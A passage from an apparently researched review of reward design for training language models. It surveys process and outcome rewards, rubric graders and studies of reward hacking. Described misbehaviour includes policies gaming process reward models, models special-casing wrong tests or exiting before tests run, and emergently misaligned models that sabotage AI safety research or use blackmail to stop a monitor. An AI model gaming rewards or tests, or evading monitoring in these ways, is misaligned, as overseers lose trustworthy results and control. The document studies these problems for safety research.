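| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Process, last step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.48 |
| Process, lowest step | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Rubric | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 |

The last two models discourage the ten-dollar rule only because a sound answer in the group raised the average. If the other four answers had all been wrong, the rubric would have given the lucky answer an advantage of +0.16. Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek's method does, turns that into +2.0, the same advantage an outcome reward of 1 would have produced. On problems the model rarely solves, this training can therefore completely cancel the effect of the rubric's lower score for a lucky answer.

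### Labels for every step

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on reasoning steps. On grade-school problems, feedback on answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, with much less labelling. Sound steps, however, required either feedback on steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. The researchers improved on the previous best results, reducing wrong answers from 16.8 to 12.7 percent and flawed reasoning among correct answers from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

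For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and used them to train a process reward model. They then used reward models to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition math problems. The process model's choice had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome model and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. The process model only selected among finished solutions, so the result doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against such a model and can learn what it scores highly.

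Labelling every step also takes several times as much work as labelling only the answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that solutions in two standard test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps.

### Training with a rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues, who catalogued the six types of unsound correct answer, replaced most of the human labelling with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. They instructed it to accept any valid method and to ask for things a grader could observe, such as a stated reason for a step, instead of "rigour" or "clear thinking". They dropped problems on which Gemini's answer didn't match the reference answer.

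Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics. People checked 1,320 of these scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low. Mang and colleagues used the scores as targets to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to read a problem, its rubric and a solution, write an analysis, and give a score from 0 to 10. The model's training reward was 1 minus a tenth of the difference between its score and Gemini's.

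The resulting rubric grader scored 0.69 at detecting correct answers with unsound reasoning, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. An ordinary process model scored 0.38, and a model given only a description of the six types scored 0.55. Of the correct answers that the rubric grader gave 0 points, 98.2 percent had unsound reasoning, as did 17.6 percent of those it gave full marks.

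The main experiment trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy received an outcome reward and the other the rubric score. All other settings were the same. Both used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of averaging the rewards of a group of responses.

Mang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if Gemini approved the reasoning as well as the answer. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the outcome-trained model solved 26.7 percent and the rubric-trained model 62.6 percent. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were about 58 and 84 percent, so the rubric also helped the model find right answers. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain when reasoning is checked amounts to about 11 problems. A problem counted as solved if any of the 1,024 attempts succeeded, which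 makes these results much weaker evidence about a model's typical attempt. The rubric-trained model also did better on the three other benchmarks, by smaller margins.

The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell 71 percent, from 175 to 50. Unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unproved assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for small slips.

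These counts exclude any solution that Gemini gave full marks against a rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected it. The improvement was smaller in a sample that people labelled. Of the outcome-trained model's 403 correct answers, 152 (38 percent) were unsound, compared with 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33 percent). The number of sound answers rose from 251 to 304. The rubric seems to have replaced serious errors with milder ones and added sound solutions, without making unsound answers rare.

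Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples and judged the results, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass through all three stages. The human labels give some reassurance, because they agreed with Gemini about 88 percent of the time for both models. Mang and colleagues could not determine how much of the benefit came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's skill as a teacher, because having Gemini score every step directly would have cost too much.

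### When a fluent mistake earns a high score

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on AIME 2024 problems with the process score as its only reward. This tests the effect of training on the score, which selecting among finished solutions does not.

With Skywork's process model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With Qwen's, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, which scored well because Qwen's process model scores steps by whether they contain mistakes, and that sentence contains none.

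Training raised the policy's average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. To see what Skywork's reward model was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average fell to 0.472. About 43 percent of the gain had therefore come from style. The rest survived rewording, but the policy's accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most of it.

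This was a harsh test, because AIME problems are far too hard for a model of that size, which left few right answers to reinforce. It still shows that a process score can't safely be the whole reward, since it rewarded the empty sentence, which would have earned nothing if checked against an answer key.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to use process scores while keeping the outcome in charge. Their method, PROGRS, starts with the usual outcome advantage and adds a process bonus:

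final advantage = outcome advantage + λ × adjusted process score.

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. For a correct answer, the adjusted score is the ordinary process score. For a wrong answer, it is the process score minus the average process score of all the wrong answers in the group. The bonuses for wrong answers therefore add up to zero, so one with a high process score can gain on the others without raising the total reward for wrong answers.

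In one of their examples, the model had to find the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument was tidy and earned a process score of 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average for the wrong answers in its group, left an adjusted score of 0.093.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PROGRS raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 69.7 to 74.9 percent, using half as many sampled responses per problem as the outcome-only run. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8 percent, so using unadjusted process scores was worse than using none. But an outcome-only run did better on AIME 2025, and with a 7-billion-parameter model, one also scored higher on the AMC 2023 competition, with 66 percent against 57 for PROGRS. The comparison leaves out the considerable computation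 needed to run the process model.

PROGRS was designed for fluent wrong answers, and it does much less about unsound correct ones. In the shirt example, both correct answers have an outcome advantage of +1.22 after division by the standard deviation. If λ is 0.5 and the process scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the sound answer gets +1.67 and the unsound one +1.32. Training favours the sound method but still strongly reinforces the ten-dollar rule. If all five answers were correct, the outcome advantages would be zero but every answer would still get a positive bonus, so even the worst argument would become more likely. Subtracting the average process score over the whole group would prevent that, but when Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried it with four responses per problem, accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.8 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for PROGRS.

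### Two studies with less encouraging results

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small models on puzzles that require a long chain of deductions. Half of the puzzles had a missing or altered link, so the correct response was to say that no conclusion follows. The researchers divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They tried scoring the steps with a model as judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. They tried both separating and mixing the process and outcome rewards. None of this helped any model on either set of puzzles, although they report no figures for these attempts.

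Outcome rewards did little better on the algebra puzzles, where all three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time. Placing a correct worked solution in each group of responses solved the problem, and the model that improved most reached 99.3 percent accuracy. The models had struggled because they almost never produced a sound derivation for any reward to strengthen. The study is therefore good evidence that process rewards are hard to design, but weaker evidence about models that already sometimes succeed by a mixture of sound and unsound methods.

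In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) combined a reward for the answer with a reward for the reasoning process, in different proportions. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for running much longer than the reference. They used GPT-4o as a judge to help analyse the errors.

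| Reward in training | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward alone produced the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that process-only training gave more valid steps than outcome-only training. The process-only model wrote long solutions that repeated steps and sometimes contradicted themselves, perhaps because each matching calculation earned credit whether or not it fit with the others. Giving the answer a tenth of the weight was enough to raise valid reasoning to 60 percent.

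These are single training runs, and the figures for validity come from 45 questions, so the 22 percent is about 10 solutions. A student who solved a problem by a different valid route would also match few of the reference calculations and lose most of the process reward, the same flaw that would have kept AlphaGo from learning Move 37. Mang and colleagues meant their rubrics to avoid this by accepting any method.

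### What the graders respond to

A reward model that follows the argument should lower its score when someone breaks the argument, but not when someone only rewords it. Tiwari and colleagues tested two process reward models, Qwen's and Skywork's, and found that rewording, padding or shortening a solution changed the average score by 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. When they inserted an unfounded assumption, the score fell by an average of 0.78 for Qwen's model but only 0.15 for Skywork's. Even Qwen's model still gave many of the damaged solutions high scores.

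Reward models that ignore changes in wording can still be fooled by other edits. *EST-PRM* (2026) edited 4,687 solutions without changing their correctness and scored them with five process reward models. Some models were most sensitive to the position of steps, and others to increases in the number of steps. A model that did best on ordinary solutions could do worse than others on the edited ones.

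Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the reward models' input, and the scores hardly changed. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5 percent with the question and 66.1 percent without it, compared with 64.4 percent for a single solution. Changing the numbers in the question or cutting out part of the solution affected the scores much more.

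Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is coherent, not whether it solves the problem, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. A solution usually repeats the facts it uses, so a careful human could often grade it without the question. And a reward model *should* lower its score when the numbers in the question no longer match the solution. Stronger evidence for the conclusion comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who found that the score can stay high after a false assumption is added.

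Language models that serve as judges have a related weakness. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that concluded a system was "controlled" from the facts that it was operational and had dispensers. The rule connecting those facts to the conclusion was missing. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. A judge that fills such gaps will miss the miracle steps it was supposed to catch.

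### Does a good result excuse bad reasoning?

People who know how a decision turned out have trouble judging it on its merits. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the patient died.

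The student subjects had all the relevant information the physician had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. Across five studies of medical decisions and gambles, subjects nonetheless rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. Subjects who were asked said they should not consider the result.

Human raters who label the steps of a solution could make the same mistake if they know that the final answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of model judges, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the result. The two larger judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested behaved this way, overlooking altered numbers in the middle of a solution but usually rejecting an altered final answer.

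Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, provide less direct evidence. They asked ten models to write answers with deliberately flawed explanations, then asked each model to assess what it had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' assessments matched their instructions at 0.79 when the answer was wrong and 0.58 when it was right. GPT-5 scored 0.59 with wrong answers and −0.05 with right ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored close to or above 0.9 in both cases. A right answer may have made the flaws harder to see. It may also be harder to write a flawed explanation for a right answer, in which case some of the explanations the models approved were sound.

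A judge grading the reasoning can reasonably give some weight to whether the answer is right. In the earlier example with 30 sound responses and 70 unsound ones, 24 of the 38 right answers came from sound reasoning. A judge who hasn't yet read a response should therefore raise the estimated chance that it is sound from 30 to 63 percent on learning that the answer is right. But a right answer shouldn't outweigh a specific error that the judge has found in the reasoning. And if the reward already includes a check of the answer, a judge who also uses the answer is counting it twice.

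### When evidence about the means is worth using

The economist Bengt Holmström studied a similar problem in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). An employer wants to reward good work but can see only the result, which depends partly on luck. Suppose the employer can also observe another signal, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström showed that using the signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about the worker's action that the result doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

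In symbols, let x be the result, y the signal and a the action. The signal is worthless if the probability of x and y given a can be written as

g(x, y) × h(x, a),

because the part that contains y then doesn't depend on the action.

Suppose, as before, that sound reasoning gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 20 percent. Suppose also that a grader approves sound reasoning 90 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 30 percent, whether or not the answer is right.

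| Evidence | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| Right answer, grader approves | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 to 1 |
| Right answer, grader rejects | 0.08 | 0.14 | 4 to 7 |

When an answer is right, the odds that the reasoning behind it is sound are 4 to 1. The grader's approval triples those odds, and its rejection makes the reasoning more likely unsound than sound, so the grader is useful even though it makes many mistakes. A grader that approves every right answer leaves the odds at 4 to 1, so it adds nothing to the answer key, however detailed its comments are.

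The principle has limits when the worker is a policy in training. Holmström's worker chooses an action, and the signal follows from it with fixed probabilities. A policy can also learn to change those probabilities by writing unsound arguments that the grader approves. If training raises the approval rate of unsound arguments from 30 to 90 percent, the ratio for an approved right answer becomes 0.72 to 0.18, which is 4 to 1 again. Training with the grader has then made it uninformative, even though it was informative when the developer tested it.

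*CRoS* (2026) reports a milder case. Some researchers reward reasoning that the answer depends on, which they test by deleting steps or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changes. Models trained with the deletion test wrote shorter reasoning with less useful information. Those trained with inserted mistakes explored less and corrected themselves less often, which makes sense because a model that recovers from an inserted mistake would lose the reward.

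Holmström's result also assumes a worker who is paid and who dislikes effort and risk, none of which is true of a policy. A better signal is valuable in his model because it lets the employer encourage effort while leaving less of the worker's pay to chance. For a developer, the signal is valuable only through its effect on which responses the update strengthens, and Holmström's principle doesn't determine how much weight to give it. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their grader stayed fixed while the policy changed, and that it might come to undervalue new but valid arguments. A developer can watch for both problems by having people read a sample of responses throughout training, estimating the two approval rates again, and reducing the grader's weight as those rates converge.

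## Honest code written after thinking about cheating

Rubrics and process rewards can lower the score of a solution that rests on bad reasoning. A harder case is an entirely correct solution written by a model that considered cheating first. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes a model trained only on honest solutions, some of which followed reasoning about cheating. After training, the model cheated more often than before.

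### Keeping only the honest solutions

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each task asked for a short program and listed some test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one task asked for the smallest of three numbers, but one test listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. Correct code fails that test. To pass it, a program has to special-case, which means recognising those particular inputs and returning the wrong answer.

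Azarbal and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution", or get no reward. The model special-cased 28 percent of the time.

They then removed the cheats by sampling ten solutions to each problem and keeping one at random from those that a model judge considered honest. They also checked many of the chosen solutions by hand and threw out two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.

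Finally, they deleted the encouraging prompt from the examples and trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce the solutions, including the reasoning, in response to the task alone. This training was imitation and didn't calculate a reward, but the filter acted like an outcome reward that gives 1 for honest code and 0 for a cheat. Training on the chosen responses made every token in them more likely, as a positive advantage would.

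Developers already use a similar technique, called context distillation, to make a model behave without a prompt as it did with one. This version is odd because the researchers had discarded every example in which the model cheated as prompted.

### More cheating, but not in every model

On new tasks of the same kind, the retrained model cheated significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini. A second copy, trained on honest solutions with the encouraging prompt left in, cheated less than the original.

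The second copy is a control, because further training can make a model less safe even when the text is harmless. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that training on mathematical, logical and commonsense reasoning generally made models do worse on safety tests, although one small model improved on one of them. If this effect fully explained the result here, the copy that kept the prompt should have cheated more too.

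Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions with the encouraging prompt removed led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating solutions. A commenter on the post objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt, so the model could have learned to cheat when told to. Anyone trying to produce a cheating model would have removed the prompt, and the researchers saw the most cheating when they did that with the cheating solutions.

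They then trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. All of these models cheated more than when they were trained with the prompt included.

### What the model had written

After readers asked how suspicious the reasoning was, the researchers had a model judge review the reasoning traces. Half mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an aim to pass them, and 20 percent noticed that one of the tests was wrong. The researchers considered two of ten randomly picked traces suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

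In the smallest-number task, the model noticed the wrong test and wrote, "I could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". It decided to start with the correct logic, and its program contained only that logic.

In a similar task, the model had to write a program that returns the largest of three numbers, but one test wrongly expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model planned to satisfy the tests by returning the first number in certain cases. However, the program it wrote always returns the largest, so the filter counted the solution as honest even though the model had intended to accommodate the wrong test.

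Most of the traces weren't like this, and the three percentages don't measure bad motives. A careful programmer would notice a wrong test and tell the user. Wanting to pass the tests is also normal, as long as the tests are right. A developer who dropped every trace that mentioned a test would lose half the data, including all the traces in which the model had spotted the error.

### How honest examples could increase cheating

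One commenter suggested that this training changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final choices. Since answers tend to follow from reasoning, a model that has learned to reason more about passing tests will cheat more, even though every training example ended with honest code.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model cheats only when it has set out to pass every test. Suppose training brings the share of attempts with that aim to 32 percent, as in the data, and reduces the chance of cheating in those attempts by a third.

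| Model | Aims to pass every test | Cheats when it has that aim | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom cheats, before training | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Seldom cheats, after training | 32% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Often cheats, before training | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Often cheats, after training | 32% | 40% | 12.8% |

The same training doubles cheating in one model and cuts it by almost three quarters in the other, the same pattern GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed. The increase might be temporary. If more training kept lowering the figure in the third column, the first model would cheat less than it originally did once that figure fell below about 9 percent. Another commenter expected this to happen in the real experiment if training continued for much longer.

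There is good evidence that a model's answers follow its reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from them. The four models' average safety score fell by more than a third. When the opening words came from the safest model instead, the other models' scores rose.

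Another commenter thought the filter might be responsible. Some problems are hard to cheat on, so a model that is inclined to cheat may talk about cheating there without doing it. If the filter removes the tempting problems, the remaining data will be full of such talk. The commenter was 80 percent confident that keeping one honest solution per problem would at least halve the effect on other models. The researchers replied that they had already done this. Even if the model cheated on a problem 80 percent of the time, ten independent attempts would include at least one honest solution 89 percent of the time, so the filter would have kept most of the tempting problems.

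### Hidden transfer

The content of the reasoning might not matter. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text with no apparent connection to that trait. For example, a model with some preference writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquires the preference. Researchers first showed this in pairs of models built from the same base model. GPT-4o-mini might likewise have absorbed a tendency to cheat just because the text came from a model told to cheat.

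Azarbal and colleagues tested this by training the other OpenAI models. They reasoned that a purely subliminal effect would not carry over to a different base model. Some of the effect did carry over, so they concluded that the content of the reasoning was partly responsible. They thought subliminal transfer might also contribute in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

This argument is weaker now. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) cites concurrent work in which a prompted model passed traits on to models from other families, even after researchers had filtered and paraphrased the text.

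Dixit's own experiment comes closest to a replication. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of agents using software tools, including some harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's process. The records contained only instructions, tool calls and results, and no written reasoning. Dixit trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on them, then measured how often it leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace. Dixit also trained other copies of Llama on the same records with the harmful steps removed, or on records that were harmless from the start.

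| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. As in the coding result, the bad behaviour still had an influence after it was deleted from the data. These records contained no reasoning, so suspicious thoughts can't be the only way that influence is passed on.

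However, Gemini's harmless records account for 10.9 of the 20 points by which leaking rose in the filtered condition, so the harmful instructions account for at most 9.1. The steps left after filtering were ones Gemini chose while writing about a misbehaving agent, so their order may still have reflected some of the plan. Dixit leaves open whether the influence came from the wording of the tool calls or their order. The leaking test used a single prompt, and the trained models never schemed in a separate set of tests, so the effect may be narrow.

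### The control that nobody ran

Deleting the reasoning and training on the programs alone would be the simplest way to test whether the reasoning mattered in the coding experiment. Several commenters asked for this test, and one guessed that the extra cheating would mostly vanish. The researchers agreed that it would be valuable. Another model could also rewrite the reasoning, which would keep its meaning but might remove any hidden signal. One could also separate the traces that considered cheating and rejected it from those that never raised it, to learn whether the benefit of an explicit refusal outweighs the harm of considering cheating first.

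In the discussion, Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 percent in the other models. The lower figure for GPT-4o-mini fits the suspicion that hidden transfer also contributed in that model. Azarbal later noted that in another group's related experiment, stricter filters on the reasoning had reduced the bad behaviour without eliminating it, which is compatible with both explanations.

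*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without reasoning, though in a different setting. The researchers trained models to tell obvious lies under a prompt that made lying acceptable. Afterwards, prompts resembling the training prompt could trigger other kinds of bad behaviour. Including reasoning with the lies made this less common, though it still happened. Reasoning in the training data can therefore improve what a model learns from the same kind of behaviour.

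The coding experiment was also small, with 146 examples. This let the researchers check much of the data by hand, so it is unlikely that many cheats went undetected. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so they needed no judge to identify the cheats. But both versions used the same simple coding problems, and the effect may not appear in harder work.

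### Right reasons or different words?

Azarbal and colleagues conclude that rewarding the right outcomes isn't enough and that "we might also need to reinforce the right reasons". Turner counted the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

A commenter replied that this conflates two claims. One is that what a model writes while working toward an answer affects how it behaves elsewhere. The other is that the computation that produced the writing affects it. The experiment supports the first claim. An update makes the written words more likely through whatever weight change does so most easily, and that change may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced them.

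In this experiment the two computations probably did differ. GPT-4o-mini first wrote about passing tests because a prompt told it to pass them. The prompt was gone during training, so the model had to learn to produce the same words without it. If anything, it acquired a new habit of bringing up the tests unasked. This is still a problem for outcome rewards, because a perfect check on the code didn't prevent this habit. But it doesn't show that training had reinforced the model's original reasons. Yu and colleagues' finding that answers sometimes depend little on the written reasoning is another reason not to equate that reasoning with the model's actual reasons.

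The researchers say their mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat today. Their method required a prompt that encouraged cheating, which they then deleted. One commenter wondered what ordinary training would make a model think more about cheating without ever rewarding a cheat. Another offered a plausible guess, that learning to consider how graders work, or to care about high scores, might have this effect.

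### Rewarding the recovery

A developer who finds suspicious reasoning before honest code could lower the reward for the whole response, but penalising visible reasoning can teach a model to hide it. The developer could instead reward the honest code and leave the suspicious reasoning out of the training update.

Peng and colleagues tried something similar with requests for harmful help. They started some responses with reasoning from a less safe model, then let the model being trained continue. The reward depended on the final response, and the update applied only to the tokens the trained model had added. The model could therefore be rewarded for rejecting the bad reasoning without becoming more likely to produce it. For harmless requests, they instead started with reasoning that leaned towards refusal.

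Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised average safety scores by 12.3 percent on openly harmful requests and 21 percent on disguised ones. The models also became more helpful with harmless requests that only looked dangerous. Since the ordinary training had no planted reasoning, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving the planted tokens out. The method is harder to apply to the coding traces. Peng and colleagues knew exactly where the bad reasoning ended because they had put it there, whereas GPT-4o-mini's reasoning about the tests was mixed with the reasoning that led to the correct program.

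## Training the same behaviour with different instructions or reasons

GPT-4o-mini cheated more after researchers trained it on honest programs with the prompt that encouraged cheating removed. Other researchers have made the reverse change, a technique called inoculation prompting. They leave the cheating in the training data, add an instruction that requests or permits it, and remove the instruction after training. Models trained this way often behave better than models trained on the same responses without the instruction.

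In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that an instruction given during training can affect which habits a model keeps once the instruction is removed. They tested two harmless habits by rewriting the answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then training GPT-4.1 to reproduce them. The model also used both habits in ordinary conversation. In another run, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When they removed that line after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the line was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them.

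Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training has little to change. Nothing in the prompt explains the capitals, so the model learns to use them as a general habit.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea in a formula. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the probability that the original model gives response y to task x in context C. Adding an instruction changes the log probability of the response by

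A = log π₀(y | x, instruction) − log π₀(y | x, no instruction).

If the instruction is in the prompt during training, the reward has to produce only the part of the change that the instruction doesn't. Suppose a model cheats on 1 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent when told it may, and that training raises cheating to 90 percent in both cases. Without permission, training has to make cheating 90 times as likely, a change of 4.5 in log probability. With permission, it has to make cheating only 1.5 times as likely, a change of 0.4. Both models end up cheating equally often in training, but most of the second model's increase comes from the permission.

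### The production study and its replications

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the technique to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They tested whether a model that learns to cheat at coding also starts to misbehave elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. The coding tasks came from Anthropic's real training and had loopholes, which the researchers described in the model's prompt or in documents they trained it on. One trick was to make the program exit before the tests could run.

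Once the model had learned to cheat, it misbehaved in ways that had never earned a reward. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged research on AI safety. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent across all the study's tests. It lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt called the cheating acceptable. With that prompt, the model still cheated on the coding tasks but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

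In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this result with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, and hints about how to cheat. They measured misconduct by averaging ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations run and judged by another model. The other two came from scenarios in which Llama could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking securities law.

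In five runs without permission to cheat, the models that learned to cheat had misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Other models received a prompt saying that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

A replication at the UK AI Security Institute gave less clear results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models from two families. All the models learned to cheat when told about the loopholes, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. Even in the runs the researchers selected as the worst for wider misconduct, it averaged only 4 to 6.4 percent. They then trained one small model six times with different prompt wordings, and misconduct in the blackmail and framing scenarios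 was highest with inoculation prompts.

This is weak evidence that permission backfires, since each wording had only one run and there was little misconduct to prevent. The researchers also used a training setting that they later suspected of suppressing the effect. But the result means the benefit Anthropic found may depend on the model and how it is trained.

### Does the cheating stop too?

These studies tested whether cheating on code led to other misconduct. Developers also want the cheating itself to stop once the permission is removed, and results on that vary widely.

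Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation on their arithmetic puzzle, in which a model could edit the test instead of solving the problem. They gave each training prompt an extra sentence about passing the test. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time during training, but almost never when prompted without that sentence.

Inoculation prompts had more modest results in a benchmark that compared several remedies. The benchmark used Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. The model cheated less than 0.1 percent of the time before training and 79 percent afterwards. The researchers tried several inoculation prompts, with three runs for each set-up. Some runs ended with little cheating, but in others the model learned to cheat almost every time, even without the prompt. The prompt that best prevented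 cheating also did the most damage to the model's coding.

Detecting cheating worked better in this benchmark. With a perfect detector, penalising cheating solutions kept the cheating rate at about zero, and discarding them kept it to 0.9 percent. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained on the same problems without the loophole. But few developers have a perfect detector, and the benchmark shows how a fairly good one can fail.

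A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. A detected cheat lost the 3 points. If the detector catches 90 percent of cheats, the average reward for cheating is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that fails earns 0.5, so training still favours cheating on problems the model can't yet solve. In one run with a detector of this accuracy, the model did learn to cheat. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points before cheating earned less than an honest failure. A larger penalty would also punish honest solutions more heavily when the detector wrongly flagged them.

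### Discouraging misconduct first, then permitting it

In reinforcement learning, inoculation prompting will probably make the model cheat more, because the model reads the permission to cheat before it attempts the task. A model that cheats on every task gets no practice in writing correct code. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a paper presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, avoids this problem by using two prompts.

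The model first writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misconduct, such as an instruction never to hard-code the tests. The researchers score these responses with the usual reward, then swap the prompt for one that permits misconduct before updating the model. The model therefore learns from an honest response as an example of not cheating when cheating was allowed, and from a cheating response as an example of doing what the prompt allowed. The experiment with GPT-4o-mini's honest programs made the switch in the opposite direction by deleting the encouragement to cheat.

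The paper reports that the method reduced four kinds of misconduct: writing to suit the evaluation criteria at the expense of quality, writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the test function, and flattering the user. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each request and was then trained on the one that scored best on a flawed measure, such as a count of keywords. Using the same prompt for writing and training increased gaming of the measure, whether the prompt encouraged gaming, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive of it than the writing prompt.

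A general suggestion to overfit the criteria worked better than a description of the particular trick. That is useful because developers often can't predict which trick a model will find.

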